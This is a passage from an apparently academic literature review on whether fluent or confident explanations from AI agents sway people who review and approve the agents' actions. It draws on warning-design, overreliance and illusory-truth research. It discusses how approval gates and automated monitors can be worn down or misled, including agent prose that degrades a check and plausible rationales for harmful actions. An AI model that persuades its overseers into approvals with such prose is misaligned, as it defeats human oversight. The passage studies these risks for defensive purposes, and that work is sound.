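A randomised experiment gave a better estimate of the effect of warning design. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning, and click-through fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. After allowing for an extra dialog in Firefox, they estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates.

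A follow-up experiment separated the effects of wording and visual design. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote Chrome's warning in short, plain sentences, which lowered its reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. They also designed a new layout with a bright button for the safe choice and the option to proceed hidden behind a link.

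| Wording | Layout | People who turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 30.9% |
| Plainer | Original | 32.1% |
| Plainer | New | 58.3% |

The plainer wording alone changed what people did by only 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, although in a separate survey it raised the share of people who correctly identified the threat from 37.7% to 49.2%. The new layout had a much larger effect, which lasted for months after Chrome adopted it.

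This result is some evidence against the view that readable text strongly influences decisions. The comparison tested more than fluency, since the plainer version also left out technical details and had a slightly larger button for proceeding. A warning is also meant to discourage people from going ahead, whereas an agent's explanation is usually meant to encourage it. Still, if easy reading made a message much more persuasive, the plainer warning should have persuaded more people to turn back. One likely reason for the small effect is that people hardly read the warning. Chrome users made half of their decisions about SSL warnings within 2.1 seconds, which is enough time to notice a bright button but hardly enough to consider a paragraph.

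Most Chrome users saw no more than one SSL warning a month, while a developer using an agent may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. A layout that held people's attention for months in a browser might lose its effect much sooner in approval prompts.

### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the harm outlasts a tiring session. Reviewers have their own work to finish, but must also judge each action, keep track of a multi-step plan and foresee what could go wrong. The agent produces text faster than anyone can review it, so people resort to shortcuts. As they hand over more of the work, they also lose practice in the skills they need to recognise a mistake.

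This extends an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such summaries and plans make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals becomes an even worse guide to quality.

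The authors answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary but do not expect them to solve the problem, because reading explanations takes the same attention that heavy use of agents wears down, and no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session. They therefore want employers to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and plant known errors to check whether people still catch them.

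They make a stronger case for fatigue than for a lasting loss of skill. Much of their evidence for lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' own accounts. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, which they propose to test by checking whether an agent's style changes as its user shows signs of tiredness.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a tired reviewer may accept a rationale as long as it is fluent. Fatigue would then make fluency more important, because the reviewer checks only whether the text sounds right. If reviewers instead stop reading the explanations, fluency should matter less as the prompts accumulate. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by varying the explanations' readability both early and late in a session.

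### The gap between prompts and plans

People who worry about fluency can reply that users clearly do read some approval requests. Users who reject 39% of plans must be looking at many of them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, while plans and file edits come with the most detailed information. A plan is mostly the agent's own prose. The wording of an explanation may therefore have little influence on the many prompts that people skim, but more on the few plans they read.

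An error in a plan can also affect every step that follows. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. A reviewer who approves a clear, sensible plan may then feel little need to examine the commands that carry it out.

But the 39% figure can't show that wording changes decisions. People may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean they caught a danger. Plans also involve larger decisions than most commands do. If agents submitted plans as often as commands, people might start to approve plans automatically too.

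Anthropic designed the automated check to see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own prose, because that prose might persuade it to make a bad decision. When the engineers included the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the check performed worse on actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The check is a model, which does not become less careful after repeated prompts as a person might, so habit can't explain the decline. But the engineers added both kinds of text together, so the agent's messages may not have caused it, and people may not respond to such text as a model does.

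Auto mode could make the wording of explanations matter more when users still have to approve an action. After auto mode's check blocks an action, the agent may ask the user directly for permission, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Someone who gets only a few such requests has less chance to form a habit of approving them and more time to read the agent's explanation.

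## The case that clear explanations make approval safer

A third view is that readable text protects the reviewer when it makes the action easier to check. On this view, the problem with "I plan to delete old backup files" is that it leaves out the folder called `latest`, not that it reads smoothly. An equally smooth explanation, "This deletes two folders, and the second holds last night's backup," would lead most reviewers to refuse.

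### When ease is a fair guide to truth

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend the habit of believing what is easy to process. They use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard, under which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs often enough, which they define as more often than chance. Repetition makes statements easier to process, and Reber and Unkelbach expect true statements to be repeated more often than false ones. For example, the Great Pyramid has one correct height and many possible incorrect ones, so a reader should see the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one.

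In their worked example, 90 of the 100 statements that someone has met before are true, and the person judges 60% of them true because they feel easy. The person correctly accepts 54 true statements and correctly rejects 4 false ones, which makes 58% of the judgments right. In general:

accuracy = t × j + (1 − t) × (1 − j)

Here t is the share of statements that are true and j is the share the person believes. Accuracy is above 50% whenever t and j are both above 50%. If only 40% of the statements were true, the same person would be right 48% of the time.

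But this person accepts 60% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones, so their sensitivity (d′) is zero. Their accuracy comes entirely from the mix of statements, and someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Reber and Unkelbach also assume that both kinds of error are equally harmful, which is rarely true of approval decisions. Their argument supports trusting requests in general, but it gives a reviewer no reason to trust one request more than another.

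That would require accurate statements to be fluent more often than inaccurate ones. Suppose two sources each give accurate explanations 90% of the time. The first writes less smoothly when it has the facts wrong, and the second writes well whether or not its facts are right. Bayes' theorem gives the last two columns.

| Source | Accurate explanations that read smoothly | Inaccurate explanations that read smoothly | Chance that a smooth one is accurate | Chance that a clumsy one is accurate |
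|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less smooth when wrong | 80% | 40% | 95% | 75% |
| Smooth either way | 99% | 99% | 90% | 90% |

Clumsy wording from the first source raises the chance of an error from 10% to 25%, which might justify checking again. The second source's wording is unrelated to its accuracy.

Reber and Unkelbach accept that their defence fails for advertising and political campaigns, where a source may repeat false claims on purpose. In an experiment they describe, Unkelbach trained people on statements that were false when easy to read and true when hard to read, and afterwards people were more likely to believe the hard-to-read ones. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also supports the idea that people learn from their surroundings what fluency means. Reviewers could therefore learn to distrust smooth explanations, but an approval gate seldom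 gives them the feedback they would need.

### Making checks cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against what they stand to gain, and often accept the answer because checking isn't worth the trouble. In a simple version of this account, a reviewer checks when:

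p × q × L > k

Here p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the request is dangerous, q is the chance that a check would reveal the danger, L is the loss that catching it would prevent, and k is the time the check takes, with L and k both measured in seconds. Suppose a reviewer thinks that 1% of deletions are dangerous, expects a check to catch 80% of those, and would need an hour to repair the damage from one. Checking then saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 3,600 ≈ 29 seconds of repair time on average, so the reviewer will make a check that takes ten seconds but skip one that takes a minute.

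An explanation can change either side of this inequality. If it points to the folder that matters, it may cut k from a minute to ten seconds, and the reviewer will check. If it only sounds reassuring, it may lower p from 1% to 0.2%. A check is then worth about six seconds, so the reviewer will skip even a ten-second check. Optimists and pessimists about clear explanations could therefore each be right about some explanations.

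Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system, usually about 80% accurate, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw the system's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

People who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but the route made no reliable difference in the smaller ones. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts. In one version, the route changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

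Other participants got the route in words, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the drawing, and about as many as people who got no explanation. The words were simple, but participants had to trace every step through the maze to use them. An agent's written explanation can have the same problem if the reviewer must work out which part of the command each phrase refers to.

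The drawn routes had advantages that an agent's explanation may lack. The researchers made sure every wrong suggestion came with a visible error, whereas a language model can write a plausible reason for a bad action. The maze also contained everything needed to check the answer, but a deletion command does not.

### Explanations that raise every approval

Earlier experiments had more discouraging results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants suggested answers and showed its confidence. Some people also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

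The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's suggestions, whether right or wrong, and did not significantly improve accuracy overall. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the suggestion and the confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the suggested answer. Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the suggested answer improved people's performance by about 5% when the system was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

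The logic questions come close to testing a source that is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. The researchers condensed a test-preparation book's explanation of each correct answer, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at a similar length. Readers could not tell from the style which argument was sound.

Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that the reviews may have been too easy for explanations to save any effort, while the logic arguments may have been too hard to check. This is plausible, but it could make their account impossible to refute, since any failure can be explained afterward by saying that checking wasn't easy enough. Their fifth study partly addresses this by measuring how much people value an explanation. Participants would give up about 19 more credits out of 100 to work with drawn routes than with written ones, which matches the difference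 in overreliance.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations written by language models. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics questions with a model's answers. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with 25 people for each explanation format.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
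|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. People were as accurate overall with the full reasoning as with the two-sided format (60.4%), and even the one-sided argument increased acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so many of these differences could be due to chance. People did accept wrong answers least often with the two-sided format, and that error matters most at an approval gate. But they called the one-sided argument helpful more often than the two-sided format (83% vs. 72.4%), so a company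 that chose a format by asking its users might pick the riskier one.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it seem more authoritative. It cites a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies were associated with less overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that few people inspect the evidence behind links, so the benefit of sources may not come from reading them. People approving an agent's action might also not open a link to its log.

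If easy checking is what helps, just rewriting an explanation in plainer language should do little. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) rewrote three models' solutions to mathematics problems and measured how well raters could judge the answers. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that raters judge correctly and incorrectly when they see no justification. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

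Raters gained more from new information about possible errors than from easier reading. Simpler language lowered the score by 0.06 to 0.08 on school arithmetic problems and had small, mixed effects on competition problems. Comparing each solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointing out where they disagreed raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 across both sets of problems. The raters were language models, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with those of 19 students, so people might respond differently.

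### The most an explanation could be worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to set an upper limit on an explanation's value. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each pattern of facts occurs with each outcome and always makes the best decision the facts allow. No person with the same facts can do better on average.

An explanation computed only from the facts of the case and the AI system's output provably adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can help only by getting a less than ideal reader to make better use of the facts, so its benefit can't exceed the gap between the quality of that reader's decisions and the ideal reasoner's.

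In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. Suppose that refusing a safe request loses one minute and approving a dangerous one loses 20. Suppose also that the screen contains enough information to identify 40 of the dangerous requests. The other ten look safe because the danger comes from something the agent did earlier.

| Who decides | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Someone with no information about individual requests, who does best to refuse everything | 950 minutes |
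| The earlier reviewer, who refuses 60% of dangerous requests and 10% of safe ones | 495 minutes |
| An ideal reasoner who sees the screen | 200 minutes |
| An ideal reasoner who also knows what the agent did earlier | 0 minutes |

An explanation that only restates what is on the screen could save this reviewer at most 295 minutes. To save the other 200 minutes, it would need to add facts about the agent's earlier actions. The agent may well have those facts, but if it supplies them in its own words, the reviewer has to trust that they are accurate.

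Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from Bansal and colleagues' review tasks. The explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In another study, where people had to spot fake hotel reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 7 to 10 points.

The hotel result is weaker evidence for explanations because highlighting random words also produced a gain of 7 points. According to Bansal and colleagues, people working alone on this kind of task were right about half the time, while the AI system was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people follow the system more would have improved their accuracy, even if it taught them nothing about the review. Judging explanations by overall accuracy has the same problem when an agent's requests are nearly always safe, because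 anything that makes people approve more often will raise accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also argue that an explanation can help even if it doesn't let people verify the answer. A general warning that a system is unreliable doesn't verify anything about a particular case, but it can lead people to rely more on their own knowledge. Similarly, an agent that says "I have not looked inside these folders" gives the reviewer no evidence about whether the deletion is safe, but it does give them a reason to check the folders.

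### The same facts, organised around consequences

The most direct evidence for this view comes from the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, which tested two screens besides the short description and the exact arguments. One added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's actions. The other organised the same facts as the log around the action's consequences.

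In the invoice example, the consequence screen quotes the user's restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, reviewers can read that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. They can open the log entries behind this statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so reviewers must still compare the action with the restriction themselves.

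The table compares all four screens. Its last two columns are rough values calculated from the pooled counts.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Workload score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
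| Organised around consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

From the first screen to the last, people became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (a higher d′) and readier to refuse (a lower c). The second change is a drawback when danger is rare, because people refuse more safe requests. If the same rates held for 1,000 requests with 50 dangerous ones, people shown the short description would approve about 28 dangerous requests and refuse 79 safe ones. People shown the consequence screen would approve 12 and refuse 135. In practice, the low-prevalence effect would probably make people more lenient on either screen.

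The easiest screen had the worst results, but it also contained the least information, so missing facts rather than fluency could explain them. Only the last two screens contained the same facts, and of those, the one that took less time had better results. After adjusting for differences such as the length of the task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organising the facts around consequences reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the change may have made no difference.

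People who used the consequence screen also answered more questions about the requests correctly than those who used the log (81.7% against 76.7%), and their confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better. However, the screen did not help when the violation depended on a link across several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests both with the screen and with the log. A single sentence may be too short to convey a chain of files, each built from the last.

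The consequence statement also differs from an agent's explanation because the agent doesn't write it. Hossain and colleagues' design produces it from a separate record of the agent's tool calls and files, without using the agent's own account. The study therefore supports using clear summaries of trustworthy records, but it did not test whether a clear explanation by the agent helps or harms.

Participants saw only correct statements, but the software that would have to produce them missed 13 of 120 violations in a separate test. A reviewer who relied on the statements might approve one of these missed violations more readily than someone reading the raw log. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and propose a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

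When the software detects a violation, it can also block the action without involving a person. Blocking cut the number of runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, but each agent completed four fewer safe tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the software lacks the evidence to decide. In those cases it can also provide the least information about the consequences, so the screen would have to show clearly what is missing.

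## Does ease of processing make claims seem true?

The case against fluent explanations depends on the premise that people believe a statement more when it is easy to process. Psychologists have tested this for almost 50 years, mostly by repeating statements. But a reviewer often reads an agent's explanation only once, so experiments that make a statement easier to process without repeating it are more relevant. Their results are much less consistent than those of the repetition experiments.

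### Repeated statements

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave students 60 plausible statements that few of them would know to be true or false, such as "Basketball became an Olympic discipline in 1925". The students rated on a seven-point scale how certain they were that each one was true or false. They did this three times, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the rest were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the other statements did not change. Ratings rose for both true and false repeated statements.

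Later experiments found the same illusory truth effect with many other kinds of statement. Researchers measure it by comparing either a person's first and second ratings of the same statement, or the person's ratings of repeated and new statements in one session. Across the 51 studies in *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), the effect was about 0.39 standard deviations by the first measure and 0.50 by the second.

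*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The raw average effect was 0.57, but small studies that found no effect seem to be missing from the literature. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.37 means that the average person's rating of repeated statements is higher than about 64% of people's ratings of new ones, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia and general knowledge statements (0.41).

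These results apply to an agent that makes the same claim several times. It might state in its plan that newer copies exist, mention them again in a progress update, and then give them as the reason for a deletion. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber (2017), in *The informative value of type of repetition*, found that statements also gained credibility when they were paraphrased. Ye and colleagues' estimate for paraphrases (0.63) was no smaller than for exact repetition (0.36), though the paraphrase estimate came from only 16 of their 366 effect sizes.

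According to the formal model in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, believing repeated claims makes people's beliefs more accurate when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. This is presumably because errors are less likely than true statements to be repeated. That reasoning fails if an agent misreads a log early in a session, because the mistake stays in the text the agent works from, and the agent may keep repeating it.

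### Statements that people read once

The best-known evidence that ease of processing makes claims seem true even without repetition comes from colour contrast. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in colours that stood out well (blue and red) and others in fainter ones (green, yellow and light blue). Students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones more often.

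In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) put the difference due to color contrast at a small 0.13 standard deviations, about a quarter of the figure they quote for repetition. Other experiments on contrast found much larger effects, including 0.51 in Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) and between 1.09 and 1.65 in Unkelbach (2007). These estimates differ more than tenfold, so either the effect depends heavily on details of the experiment or some of the results are due to chance.

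*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) describes two online studies that failed to replicate a 2008 result. Hansen and colleagues had reported that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several that were hard to read. In the new studies, people read the high-contrast statements faster, so the higher contrast did make reading easier. But neither the contrast nor a sudden change in it affected which statements people called true. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

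The agent chooses the words of its explanation but usually not their colour, which is up to the designer, so experiments on wording are closest to the smooth and clumsy versions of the backup explanation. *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments* (Schmidt and Heck, 2024) reports three experiments using trivia statements, each written in a simple and a complex form. In the first two, people took longer to read the complex sentences but were no less likely to call them true. The same two experiments did find an effect of repetition, and they had enough participants to make a sizeable effect of syntax unlikely.

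Rhyme has been more successful at making claims seem true. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) showed some people sayings such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" and showed others a version ending in "unmasks". People judged the rhyming versions more accurate, and *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* cites this result as evidence that ease persuades. But a rhyme may also make a saying sound like an old proverb, which readers might trust for its age. Rhyme's advantage shrank when the researchers told people to separate a saying's poetic form from its content. Agents rarely write in rhyme, so this result matters mainly as evidence that style can influence judgments of truth at all.

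Additions to a text can also make its claims more believable. *When photos backfire* (Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, 2021) cites earlier work in which people were more likely to believe a claim that came with a related photo, even though the photo was no evidence for it. One explanation is that the photo helps readers picture what the claim describes. If so, a screenshot of a backup folder could make "newer copies exist" more believable without showing how new the copies are.

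### Why ease might feel like truth

One theory is that people learn to associate ease of processing with truth because of the link between repetition and truth that Reber and Unkelbach describe. People then rely on ease when they don't know whether a claim is true, which misleads them when the ease comes from clear type or from repetition of a falsehood.

If people learned to associate ease of processing with truth, training should be able to reverse the association. Unkelbach reversed it by training people on obvious statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher," and making the true ones hard to read. After each answer, he told people whether they were right. The reversal carried over to repetition, so when people later judged difficult statements, new ones seemed truer than ones they had seen before.

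A second theory is that ease affects belief through familiarity. A statement that is easy to read feels familiar, so the reader assumes that someone else has said it and concludes that it is probably true. In support of this, Bacon (1979) found that people rated statements as truer when they thought the statements were repeated, whether or not they were. Telling people that they have seen a statement before makes it seem somewhat truer, though less so than actual repetition, and this part of the effect can't come from ease of reading.

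Unkelbach and Rom (2017) proposed a third explanation, the referential theory. A statement such as "The ice cream cone was invented in the USA in 1924" brings several ideas to mind, including ice cream cones, the United States and the 1920s. Reading it strengthens the links between those ideas in memory. When people read the statement again, the ideas fit together better, and they take this coherence as a sign of truth. The statement also becomes easier to process, but that ease need not cause the belief. The theory explains why a paraphrase of an earlier statement also seems truer, since it connects the same ideas. Udry and Barber, cited by Ye and colleagues, argue that repeating the ideas isn't enough if the second statement relates them in a way that conflicts with the first.

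These theories predict different effects when a reviewer reads a well-written explanation once. If people have learned that claims that are easy to process tend to be true, smooth prose should raise belief directly. Under the familiarity theory, smooth prose could also raise belief, but only if the ease makes the claim feel familiar. Under the referential theory, smooth prose should matter little unless it helps the reader connect the ideas, and a false story with well-connected ideas could persuade even in awkward prose.

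Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello tested whether people treat ease from clear colours and ease from repetition alike. In their first experiment, 45 students learned that easy statements were false. For some, the easy statements were in clear colours, and for the others they were repeated. Both groups then judged difficult statements, half of which were true. The students trained on colour called 51% of the faint statements true and about 46% of the clear ones, so the training had worked. The students trained on repetition still called 62% of the repeated statements true, compared with 54% of the new ones.

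In the second experiment, all the training used colour, and the final statements varied in both colour and repetition. The table shows how often the 47 students in the analysis called each kind of statement true.

| What training taught | Repeated, clear | Repeated, faint | New, clear | New, faint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear statements are true | 62.5% | 56% | 54% | 49% |
| Clear statements are false | 70% | 77.5% | 54.5% | 60% |

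Students who had learned that clear statements were false trusted faint ones more, but they believed repeated statements even more than the other group did. This conflicts with Unkelbach's finding that the training carried over to repetition, perhaps because only repetition varied in his final test and participants had no colours to help them tell the two kinds of ease apart. The groups were small (26 and 21 students), but the result suggests that a reviewer who learns to distrust polished writing might still believe a claim because the agent has repeated it.

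Psychologists also disagree about whether repetition makes people readier to call any statement true or worse at telling true statements from false ones. At an approval gate, the first would resemble a change in criterion (c) and the second a loss of sensitivity (d′). The results in Schmidt's doctoral thesis, *The Repetition-Based Truth Effect* (2025), favour a loss of discrimination, though a general bias towards "true" may still describe the effect under some conditions. The response times in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* do show such a bias, along with faster reading and a faster build-up of evidence that the statement is true. Ye and colleagues found that repetition raised the perceived truth of true statements (0.46) about as much as that of false ones (0.33), which fits a bias better. Data from individual answers might settle the question, and *Introducing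 the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) has pooled such data for 12,249 participants from 59 studies.

### Knowledge and plausibility

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to some people who know the right answer. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found this with statements such as "A sari is the name of the short plaid skirt worn by Scots", which they repeated to people who could correctly name the kilt when asked. They proposed that fluency often takes precedence over knowledge, a model that *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) re-examines. An administrator who made the backups may therefore still find a false claim about them more believable when it is repeated. The experiment does not show that smooth wording alone would have the same effect.

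Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) found that repetition increased belief even in statements commonly known to be false. Ye and colleagues, however, note that repetition does not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements. One reason for the disagreement is that belief in an absurd statement is so low that any effect of repetition is hard to detect.

If repetition shifted every statement 0.37 standard deviations towards "true", the share of people who believe a statement would rise from 50% to 64%, or from 2% to only about 5%. An experiment would need many more people to detect the second change, although the underlying shift is the same. Agents' claims usually fall in the plausible range, where a shift changes the most decisions. A reviewer who has not looked at the server could easily believe either that newer copies exist or that they don't.

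### Attention, warnings and payment

The size of the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a statement. The table groups Ye and colleagues' estimates accordingly, in standard deviations.

| During the first encounter | Size of the effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People only read or heard the statements | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each statement was | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
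| People judged whether each statement was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| No warning that some statements might be false | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| A warning that some statements might be false | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 |

Judging whether a statement is true on first reading nearly removes the effect. Brashier and colleagues (2020) also found this when people read statements as fact-checkers. This may be partly because people remember their first answer and repeat it. The protection also seems to wear off after about two days. A reviewer at an approval gate is in principle judging claims on first reading, but may have seen them before. If the agent mentioned the newer copies in an earlier progress update that the reviewer skimmed, that first encounter was closer to the top row of the table.

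The general warnings in the table made no reliable difference once Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. It is unclear from many older papers whether participants received a warning, so the comparison is less certain. More specific advice works better. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), in *Unveiling the truth*, reduced the truth effect by explaining it to people and asking them to prevent it. A standard notice that "AI can make mistakes" resembles the general warnings.

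The effect reversed when people learned after the first encounter which statements were false. They later rated those statements below new ones, by 0.90 standard deviations on average. Phrases that cast doubt on a claim, such as "it is unlikely that", reduced the effect to roughly zero (0.01). Simple "false" labels reduced it less, to 0.27. Each of these estimates by Ye and colleagues is based on five to ten effect sizes. An agent's "I think newer copies exist" expresses much milder doubt than the phrases in those experiments, so it may not protect the reviewer as well.

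*Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes work by Pennycook and colleagues in which a "False" stamp on some headlines helped people judge headlines but also made the unstamped ones seem more accurate, including those that were false. A gate that marked some of an agent's claims as unsupported could similarly make people trust the unmarked ones too much, unless the software had checked every claim.

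In experiments by Speckmann and Unkelbach (2022), paying people for correct answers did not remove the effect of repetition. This weakens the objection that the laboratory effect comes from people who don't care about trivia, although a small bonus differs from the prospect of losing a company's data. Time pressure doesn't seem to make the effect larger either. In *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) expected hurried people to rely more on fluency, but in three experiments they did not. This is some evidence that being in a hurry doesn't make a reviewer easier to sway with a fluent rationale, though being tired still might.

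Companies would also struggle to screen for reviewers who resist the effect, because the size of the effect in any one person varies so much between tests that a low score on one does little to predict the next.

### When every explanation is equally easy

People appear to judge ease by comparison. In a 2009 experiment, Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke found that repetition made statements seem truer only when people judged a mixture of repeated and new statements. Most research uses mixed lists, so the usual estimates may be too high when everything is equally easy to process. Ye and colleagues could not settle this, because only five of their effect sizes came from experiments that gave repeated and new statements to different people. Those five averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61.

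This supports the objection that ease of processing cannot make one request look safer than another if every explanation is equally polished. The shell command on the same screen is harder to read than the explanation, but people in the experiments compared statements by judging whether each was true, and a reviewer doesn't judge a command that way. The contrast with the command may make the explanation more inviting to read, but the truth effect experiments don't show that it makes the explanation more believable.

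Replacing an agent that writes clumsily with one that writes well could provide the missing comparison. By Dechêne and colleagues' reasoning, the new agent's explanations might seem unusually credible at first, then lose that advantage as reviewers get used to them. Aktepe and Heck found no effect of a sudden change in colour contrast, which is a reason to doubt this, although they tested type that was easier to see rather than better writing.

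### When people discount ease

People may also disregard a feeling of ease if they can see that it has an irrelevant cause. Oppenheimer (2004) showed this with judgments of how common surnames are. Famous surnames come to mind easily, which should make them seem common, yet people tended to underestimate their frequency. They apparently realised that fame explained the ease and overcorrected for it.

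According to Schwarz (2018), people treat ease as information about a statement only when they think the statement caused it, even if the actual cause is incidental. To discount the ease, they have to notice it and connect it with another cause. Readers can easily notice a rhyme, and the instruction to ignore poetic form reduced its effect, but ordinary clear prose is harder to notice.

A reviewer who knows that language models write smoothly whether or not they are right has good reason to discount smoothness. But the reviewer could overcorrect, as happened with the surnames, and distrust an accurate explanation because it reads well. The reviewer might then refuse more safe requests. Making the text ugly or hard to read is a separate remedy, and the evidence for it is mixed.

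Discounting also makes the fluency theory difficult to test. Schmidt argues that the theory can explain why simple syntax had no effect only by assuming that people discounted the ease. A supporter could then explain a positive result by saying that people relied on ease and a negative one by saying that they discounted it. The theory therefore makes a firm prediction about agents' explanations only if someone specifies beforehand when reviewers will notice the smooth writing and what they will attribute it to.

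## Do fluency and confident wording raise certainty without accuracy?

The truth effect experiments mostly measure whether people believe a statement, but a reviewer's behaviour may depend more on how certain they feel about it. A reviewer who only leans towards believing that newer copies exist might still look for them, while one who feels sure sees no reason to.

### Ease and certainty in the laboratory

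In *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing* (Kelley and Lindsay, 1993), people read a list of words and then answered general knowledge questions, such as what Buffalo Bill's surname was. For some questions the list contained the correct answer (Cody), and for others a related wrong one (Hickok). Having read an answer made people give it more often, more quickly and with more confidence, whether it was right or wrong. When an answer came to mind easily, they apparently took that as a sign that they knew it.

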